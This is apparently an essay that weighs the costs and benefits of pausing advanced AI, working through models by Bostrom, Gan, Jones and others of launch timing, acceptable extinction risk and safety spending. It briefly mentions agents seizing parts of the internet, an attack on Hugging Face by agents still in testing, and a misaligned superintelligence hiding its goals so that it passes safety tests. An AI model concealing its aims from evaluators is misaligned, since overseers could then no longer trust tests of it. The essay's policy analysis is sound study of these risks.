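Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had begun to advance drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports his fear that, within 6 to 12 months, a slightly more capable swarm of agents could seize much of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching an agreement with China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes him as writing that an extra year or two of safety research could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong."

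He kept his hopes for medicine. Someone who expects AI to save millions of lives a year can consistently support a delay if they think a catastrophe is likely enough and extra time would help prevent it. If the risk is 10 per cent and a two-year delay removes a quarter of it, the risk falls by 2.5 points. Even if mature AI would prevent every death in the world, a two-year delay would need to lower the risk by only about 1.5 points to break even.

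The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal, but President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". China's government called it fearmongering. Sceptics in the West suspected the companies of wanting to save money or keep out competitors. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a column in The Irish Times, calls these suspicions natural but still supports a slowdown, since the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain.

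Opponents of slowing AI point to the patients who would die waiting. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, quoted in Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." A columnist argues in El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* that few people notice the victims of delaying AI, as Mokyr argued about drugs. Hudson Institute's essay describes a similar problem during nuclear testing, when most people accepted that each megaton of fission would cause about 1,000 cases of bone cancer or leukaemia, but many dismissed the harm because nobody could identify the victims. Deaths from delay deserve the same weight as other deaths, but the possible victims of a catastrophe are just as hard to identify beforehand.

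The strength of Andreessen's argument depends on what he compares with a slowdown. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI. They deny that the choice is between having the benefits now and never having them, because they expect anyone who rushes to get neither the benefits nor a second chance. Their position depends on their near-certainty that rushing would kill everyone. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent, rushing would deliver the benefits 99 times out of 100, and the people who died during a delay would have lost a good chance of a cure.

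Other writers defend slower progress with much less certainty. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who fear a world-destroying machine should at least consider trying to stop anyone building it, rather than rushing to build a safer one first. Fist and Khan, researchers at the Institute for Progress, a policy group, warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing AI could delay cures. They recommend preparing now in case the risks come to justify a slowdown, with policies that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Preparing to slow AI would lead to fewer deaths than slowing it before anyone knows whether that is necessary.

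Competition could reduce both the harm and the benefit of a pause. If American companies paused and Chinese companies took the lead, patients might get their cures with little delay, but the danger would arrive almost as soon. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. An American pause would therefore slow China somewhat too. But an agreement to pause would be hard to verify, because a data centre training the next model looks much like one answering users' questions, as The New Indian Express points out.

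### Would a pause ever end?

Some opponents of a pause accept that a short one would do little harm but fear that it would become permanent. A regulator that lifts a pause takes the blame for any disaster that follows, while few people blame it for cures that never arrive. The law that Congress passed in 1962 still governs American drug approval, and Germany would find it very hard to reopen its reactors.

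Even a small chance of a very long pause can considerably raise the expected number of deaths from delay. Suppose governments plan a two-year pause, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it lasts 30 years. Its expected length is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30, or 3.4 years. If mature AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the expected number of lives lost rises from about 12 million to 21 million. To offset that loss, the pause would have to reduce extinction risk by 0.26 percentage points instead of 0.15.

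Some people want a long delay. Under the AI 2040 plan, which Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* criticises, the United States and China would agree to postpone superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and then prevent a tenth of deaths, the delay would lead to about 62 million deaths that it could have prevented, roughly as many as now occur worldwide in a year. Lowering extinction risk by 0.76 percentage points would offset that loss.

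Pauses can also end. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments combining DNA from different organisms because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They agreed on safety rules the following year at Asilomar in California, and most of the work soon resumed. AI companies would have even stronger reasons to restart. El Espectador's columnist notes that within two days of endorsing Amodei's call, Elon Musk announced plans for four more versions of his company's Grok model and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a series of launches.

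Governments could make a pause on AI less likely to become permanent by giving it an expiry date, so that officials would have to argue for an extension. But a company could then wait for the date instead of fixing the problem that led to the pause. Governments could instead lift the pause once a system passes specific safety tests. This would end the pause sooner if research went well, but might prolong it indefinitely if nobody could agree that a system had passed.

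Developing AI quickly also risks a long stoppage. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the case for caution as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A survivable AI disaster could frighten governments into imposing a much harsher ban than any the industry is discussing now. Germany closed its reactors after an accident in Japan, though none of its own had melted down.

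## How much AI risk would people alive today accept?

Bostrom tries to work out how long people now alive should wait in total for superintelligence and how much risk they should finally accept, which the calculation for one year's delay doesn't show. He compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation. He takes a person-affecting view, so extinction counts only as the early death of everyone alive, and he leaves future generations for later work.

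### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options: launch superintelligence now or never build it. If it is never built, people live another 40 years on average. He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, the average remaining life expectancy is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

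If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit is much lower, at 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The general formula uses the mortality hazard before launch, *m₀*, and after a successful launch, *m₁*. If a hazard stays constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by the hazard, so *m₀* is 1/40 and *m₁* is 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is *q₀* before launch and *q₁* afterwards. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

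*x* < 1 − (*q₀* × *m₁*) ÷ (*q₁* × *m₀*).

If life after launch were twice as good, the limit for 20 extra years would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit assumes that a successful launch would definitely end ageing. If the chance of ending ageing were only one in ten, and life expectancy otherwise stayed at 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would be 77 per cent.

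In the working paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people would live longer if someone developed superintelligence reasonably soon, but in the version he posted for online discussion he calls this only "plausible". He also told critics that the model is meant to show only that, on its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. Few people in the debate want to rule out superintelligence forever, so the timing of a launch matters more than the choice between now and never.

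### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die before the launch. Let *p* be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and *k* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. If the risk each year is 10% lower than the year before, *k* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

Waiting another year raises a person's chance of surviving the launch by about *kp*. Survival is worth 1/*m₁* years, so this gain is worth *kp*/*m₁* years. The person also lives one more ordinary year. But they have a chance *m₀* of dying during that year, and so of losing the (1 − *p*)/*m₁* years they could have expected from a launch. People should stop waiting when the gain equals the loss:

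*kp*/*m₁* + 1 = *m₀*(1 − *p*)/*m₁*.

Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*k* + *m₀*).

Bostrom gets the same result by finding the launch date that maximises expected remaining life. If the risk starts at *p₀*, the wait until launch is ln(*p₀*/*p*)/*k* years.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The formula gives (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.105 + 0.025) ≈ 0.19, so people should launch when the risk falls to about 19 per cent, after 9.4 years. Their life expectancy under this plan is about 910 years, compared with 700 if they launch immediately and 668 if they wait 30 years. The table applies the formula to other cases.

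| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

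Bostrom's table of waiting times shows the same pattern. Most of the waits are under ten years, and the longest occur when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. Waiting achieves little if the risk falls very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it falls very fast. A commenter who programmed the model reported a small error in the table, so the formula is safer to use. The commenter also found that if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, people should launch when it reaches 32 per cent, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years.

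The model's larger weakness is that it gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 years of life left, but it implies about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today face little danger now and much more in old age, so a delay of a few years harms them less than the model implies. At the actual death rate of 0.76 per cent a year, people in the main example should wait about 20 years, until the risk from AI is 6 per cent. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait for them is between 9 and 20 years.

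The wait also depends on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the original hazard of 2.5 per cent also gives a wait of about 20 years and a launch at a 6 per cent risk.

### Impatience and caution

The formula counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years, who expect life to improve, or who dislike gambling with their lives. The table adds these assumptions one at a time to the main example.

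| Assumption added | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3 per cent a year | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion | 21% | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years greatly reduces the value of a very long life. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33 years now, and one of 40 years is worth 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent. The paper's 97 per cent figure depends on people caring as much about their lives centuries from now as about next year.

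When life after launch is much better, discounting instead shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If life after launch is twice as good, a 3 per cent discount rate shortens the wait in the main example from 9.2 years to 6.7. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, people who discount at 3 per cent should still wait 3.6 years, until the risk is 34 per cent, because waiting makes them more likely to reach that life.

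Bostrom models risk aversion by assuming that each extra year adds less value than the one before. He points out that few people would toss a coin that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. In his medium case, the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would accept the coin toss only if winning multiplied their remaining life by more than about 2.6. The estimate of 0.74 comes from health economics, where researchers ask about ordinary lifespans, so it may not describe how people feel about living for 1,400 years.

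### Why move fast and then pause?

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. After a few weeks or months of very fast progress and perhaps a year of fast progress, he expects research to slow down because the easier problems will have been solved.

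Suppose the risk is 50 per cent when the system is ready, then falls at a rate of 90 per cent a year for three months, 50 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year after that. The risk would be 28 per cent after three months and 14 per cent after 15 months. Under the formula, waiting is better throughout the first two periods. Once progress slows to 5 per cent a year, launching is better at any risk below 32 per cent, so the best time to launch is after 15 months.

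This is why Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best launch date is often earlier. In one case, the system would normally take five years to build, but the best plan is to launch it 1.3 years from now.

He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk starts at one of seven levels between 1 and 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work cuts its risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. Before the first test, the average risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 per cent and a failure raises it to 64 per cent. The best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

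This works only if dangerous systems are more likely than safe ones to fail the tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with its makers' may hide the conflict. If so, some of the most dangerous systems could pass every test.

Better medicine would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. If researchers found a way to slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as would die in nine and a half years at present. Bostrom mentions this possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Critics object that, without an estimate, his analysis leaves out the main alternative to superintelligence for people who want longer lives.

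Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move development into military projects. If companies kept building chips during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards. If the pause came too early and achieved nothing, people might reject a later one that would have been useful. He is less worried about a leading company pausing to do extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

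### A model in which early pauses are worth more

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reaches a different conclusion about when to pause. He models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, danger builds up throughout the period, both from running each system and from moving to a stronger one.

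Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). The 75 per cent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. Let *A* be the hazard still to come, *w* the hazard of keeping the current system for a month, and *m* the rate at which a month of safety research reduces all later hazard. The net benefit of a month's pause is

*mA* − *w*.

At the start, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, so the benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Later, there is less danger ahead for new knowledge to reduce, and keeping the current system is more dangerous, so from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good. Pausing for 12 months at the start and moving the computing power for building stronger systems to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent.

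Gan then tests assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time moves only to month 2. With both changes, it moves to month 9, but pausing then leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 30 per cent from pausing at the start. A late pause could have a bigger advantage if research on the finished system were dozens of times as productive, as in the 15-month example.

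In Bostrom's model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so studying the finished system beforehand is safe. In Gan's model, a system can also do harm before launch. The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan's assumption, since OpenAI was still testing the agents involved.

Gan's main question is whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. In his example, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research must halve the system's danger almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

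One policy that can work is to spend a year entirely on safety and then resume development, provided safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe remains, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

Gan's numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If the research achieves nothing, slowing development increases the risk because people spend longer with dangerous systems, and one set of limits on computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Gan doesn't count people who die while waiting for cures, but including them would barely change the case for an early pause, because a year's deaths are under 1 per cent of the population, while the pause lowers the chance of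 catastrophe by 60 percentage points.

### People who don't exist yet

The obvious objection to Bostrom's 2026 paper is that it ignores future generations, which he had himself argued for counting. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses at least ten trillion potential human lives. But it concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

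On this impersonal view, people should wait much longer to launch superintelligence. Suppose each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value, and the launch risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. The best wait is then about 170 years, when the risk is around one in 100 million. Safety research is unlikely to keep reducing the risk that quickly for so long, and humanity could die out from another cause while waiting. If other causes carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, the best wait falls to 38 years, when the launch risk is 0.9 per cent.

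Bostrom's 2003 and 2026 papers are consistent. In 2003 he had already argued that someone with a person-affecting view should care more about speed, because people now alive benefit only if new technology arrives before they die. He told critics of the 2026 paper that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complex view, not as the right view overall, and that he thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

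The 2026 results change a lot if people give even modest weight to future generations. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9 in the main example, and the launch risk would fall from 19 to 6 per cent. In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that voters and governments mostly care about people alive now. Critics pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as counterexamples. Both sides have some evidence, but people don't need to value future generations as much as people alive today to prefer the longer wait.

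### What people want besides long lives

Many people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to grow up and the world to continue after them. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives can be a reason either to delay the launch or to hasten it. A grandmother may want to delay it for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren may want it sooner so that she lives to see it. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. This is plausible for living relatives, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive.

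Häggström thinks most people would reject the gamble outright. He doubts that the typical person, if asked, would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people often answer differently once they have thought about a question. Still, Bostrom assumes in his model that people want radically longer lives enough to gamble for them, and he doesn't test this.

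Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk figure could also represent the share of people who die. In the main example, a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of a random 19 per cent of people, about 1.5 billion, while everyone else lives 1,400 more years on average. A commenter argued that most people would find the second option horrific. Yet it leaves survivors who can have descendants, so anyone who cares about the future should prefer it to a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies.

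Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the second option has very unequal results. These are good reasons to think the second option is worse than the model implies. But they also show, as the critics argued, that an option can raise average life expectancy and still be wrong.

The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Some critics fear that a badly designed superintelligence, or a few people in control of one, could keep others alive in terrible conditions. Including a chance of outcomes worse than death would lower the acceptable risk, though nobody has a good estimate of that chance.

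### The old and the young

An average for the whole population hides a conflict between age groups. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, then under the formula someone with 10 years left to live should wait only four months, until the risk is 48 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, until it is 13 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old has even less reason to hurry, because their chance of dying this year is already as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a successful launch.

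Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and are less able to wait. Although poorer countries have younger populations, he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Someone could reply that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, so the young should count for more. Bostrom thinks this view comes from associating old age with illness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

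### Would the launch date keep moving?

If each generation counts only people alive at the time, it might keep deciding to wait. A commenter asked what would happen if the model gave a wait of three years this year and still three years next year, because the people alive then still had 40 years left on average.

This doesn't happen in the basic model, as long as safety research makes progress. The formula gives a level of risk at which to launch, and the risk falls toward that level each year. In the main example, people who start with a 9.4-year wait and recalculate after a year find that they have 8.4 years left.

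A real population could end up launching somewhat later than planned. People making a plan today expect their own death rate to rise as they age, which gives them a reason to launch sooner. By the planned date, younger people will have replaced many of them and may prefer to wait a little longer. But if the risk keeps falling, it will eventually be low enough for them too.

Bostrom describes two ways the wait could still become endless. People may put off a frightening step each time it arrives. And if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of leaders may see good reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent an endless wait, but worries that a single dominant country or an international body could keep postponing the launch.

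### Who would have to agree?

Patients normally decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who refused. Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

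Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The charge is partly fair, because Bostrom's comparison with surgery reads like a conclusion about what humanity should do, and readers could easily repeat it without his assumptions. But he states those assumptions openly, and the paper's subtitle refers to "existing people".

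Requiring consent wouldn't always favour delay, because a government that bans superintelligence also decides for dying patients who might have accepted the risk. However, a majority that votes to wait can change its mind later, while nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

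## How much is it worth spending or giving up to lower AI risk?

Bostrom counts AI's benefits mainly in extra years of life. Economists have also asked how much risk people should accept for extra income, and how much income they should give up to make AI safer.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone while it runs. Society decides how long to run it and then switches it off for good. After the AI has run for *T* years, consumption per person is e^(0.1*T*) times today's level, and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−0.01*T*).

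Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of running the AI raises consumption by a share *g* but brings a chance *δ* of losing everything, so it is worthwhile as long as *δv* is less than *g*. Society should stop when

*v* = *g* ÷ *δ*.

At the usual value of a statistical life, a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is about 6 today. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, people should run it until *v* reaches 10.

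Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. How fast this happens depends on their risk aversion, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Best run time | Consumption afterwards | Chance of survival |
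|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 98% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, at any level of risk aversion in the table. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Doubling the risk can change the answer from 40 years to none, so the model is a poor guide to how long anyone should really run an AI.

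It does show why rich and poor people might disagree. When *γ* is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a *v* of only 2.5. They would run even the more dangerous AI for about five years, while the average American would refuse to start it.

The model also exaggerates what people lose by stopping, because all growth ends when they switch the AI off. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists. In one case this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. The post also assumes that AI would bring 30 per cent growth and considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 to 0.9 per cent. Depending on risk aversion and the discount rate, the pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.3 per cent or lowers it slightly. The pause helps only when people still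 gain a lot from extra consumption, because they then plan to run the AI for a long time and benefit from the lower risk every year.

### Why longer life justifies more risk than higher income

When *γ* is 2, Jones's measure of wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Wellbeing is 6 now and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would raise it by only a sixth. If incomes would otherwise stay at today's level forever, people should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Ordinary growth would bring part of the gain anyway, which halves the highest acceptable risk to about 7 per cent.

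The value of longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because an extra year is worth as much to someone who expects to live to 150 as to someone who expects to live to 80. Jones's second model compares the two benefits. In it, society either adopts AI and faces a single, immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in exchange for those benefits.

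| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones also discounts future years at 1 per cent, so a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, without AI and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or 67 years, with it. Even if AI brought no extra income, people could accept a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 per cent.

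Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise these limits, depending on whether AI also lengthens life. Jones tries a much lower discount rate in the case of unlimited consumption. Without longer life, the limits for a *γ* of 2 and 3 fall to 3.1 and 0.9 per cent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. With the death rate halved, they rise above 90 per cent. This is partly because he adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and the population grows if the death rate falls while births stay the same. In a simpler example, he fixes births at a million a year in a world that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the death rate then doubles the population, and the highest acceptable risk is about 50 per cent.

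Like Bostrom's limit, these high limits depend on AI being the only way to get longer lives.

### From 0.28 per cent to 97 per cent

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious result. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing whether to let AI take over the economy. If all goes well, consumption grows by 30 per cent a year instead of 1.75 per cent. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner allows the takeover only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent.

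This limit falls sharply as risk aversion rises. When risk aversion is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. The limit is 45 per cent when risk aversion is 1, and about 0.001 per cent when it is 2.

Bostrom's limit for launching superintelligence now rather than never is 97 per cent. The table starts from Growiec and Prettner's limit and reaches Bostrom's by changing their assumptions one at a time, keeping each change.

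| Change | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's main case | 0.28% |
| A year of life is worth 6 years' consumption instead of 430 | 16% |
| Only people alive now count, and 2.5% of them die each year with or without AI | 16% |
| Successful AI raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 | 54% |
| Future years count as much as present ones | 98% |
| AI brings no extra consumption | 97% |

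The first change is to lower the value placed on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero when people have barely enough to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. The true multiple is probably under 100 even for Americans, since people can survive on several hundred dollars a year. Because the planner regards people as so rich, it values a year of life at about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million at American levels. People's actual choices about risk suggest a value of $250,000. Using this lower value raises the limit more than fiftyfold, so 0.28 per cent is too strict even for someone who shares the planner's other assumptions.

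Accounting for longer lives would raise the limit even without that correction. If only people alive now count and AI extends their lives to 1,400 years, the limit is 44 per cent when life is valued at the original, very high level. Growiec and Prettner accept that lower mortality would favour the gamble, but they leave it out of their main calculations. They doubt that AI would reduce other extinction risks by nearly as much as it adds.

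They discuss mortality in terms of humanity's survival, while Bostrom means the deaths of individuals. Their planner adds up average wellbeing at each moment for as long as humanity lasts. If someone dies and a newborn takes their place, the total need not change, so a world in which everyone lives to 1,400 is no better than one in which people die at 70 and others replace them. Bostrom's model counts every death of a living person but gives no weight to anyone born later. Most people care about both the living and future generations, so neither model describes what they would accept.

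Discounting makes a very long life worth much less, which explains most of the remaining gap. Someone who would accept risks near 97 per cent must therefore believe that AI would end ageing, that nothing else would, and that people should not discount their later years.

### A hundred thousand dollars each

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build AI and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year's income, since American GDP per person is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of income. The calculation does not include any benefit to future generations.

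Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP, as people stayed at home and businesses closed, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He suggests that if they would give up that much over a 0.3 per cent risk, it is reasonable to spend a large sum on a 1 per cent risk. The comparison is loose, because much of the loss came from fear and disruption rather than from a decision to spend. Jones also doubts that 4 per cent was the right amount. It comes to $3,400 a person, much less than the $30,000 that avoiding a 0.3 per cent risk is worth by his method. In 2020 he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths.

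The $100,000 is worth paying only if it removes the whole risk. In Jones's main case, money can remove at most half of a 1 per cent risk, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of that half. If *x* is total spending in years of GDP, the remaining risk in percentage points is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^*x*.

He finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. This totals 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. When he varied the assumptions at random in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was low or the spending was ineffective.

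These amounts seem far too high on the paper's own assumptions. Paying 15.8 per cent of $85,000 for ten years costs each person about $134,000, but lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. The table shows the results of solving the same equations with all ten years of cost included.

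| Assumption | Best yearly spending, Jones's equations | With all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 1% risk | 15.8% of GDP | None |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | None |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% | None |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | None |
| As many future people as live today also count | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
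| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

With the correction and Jones's other main assumptions, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was higher, at 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. Those estimates, combined with his assumptions about effectiveness, would still justify spending 8 to 16 per cent of GDP a year. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would have reason to spend only if they also care about future people or expect the money to reduce the risk by more than Jones assumes.

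The first dollars spent may well lower risk more than later ones, because researchers would presumably start with the most promising work. In Jones's formula, however, the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth. "None" in the table therefore means only that the formula doesn't justify spending at the effectiveness he assumed. It is little help in deciding whether to double a small research budget.

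Current spending is small. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022, though both figures have surely grown. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that spending should be far higher, at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He doesn't expect AI companies to provide this money voluntarily, because each can reason that its rivals will race anyway and that it might be safer than they are. He suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research.

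With a risk aversion of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up even more, sacrificing 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This is less absurd than it sounds, because consumption grows by 30 per cent a year in their successful case, and seven years of growth would make up for the sacrifice. But it would be absurd to ask people to give up that much before the growth arrives. The figure also assumes that the sacrifice removes the risk completely, so it doesn't show how much spending could actually reduce the risk.

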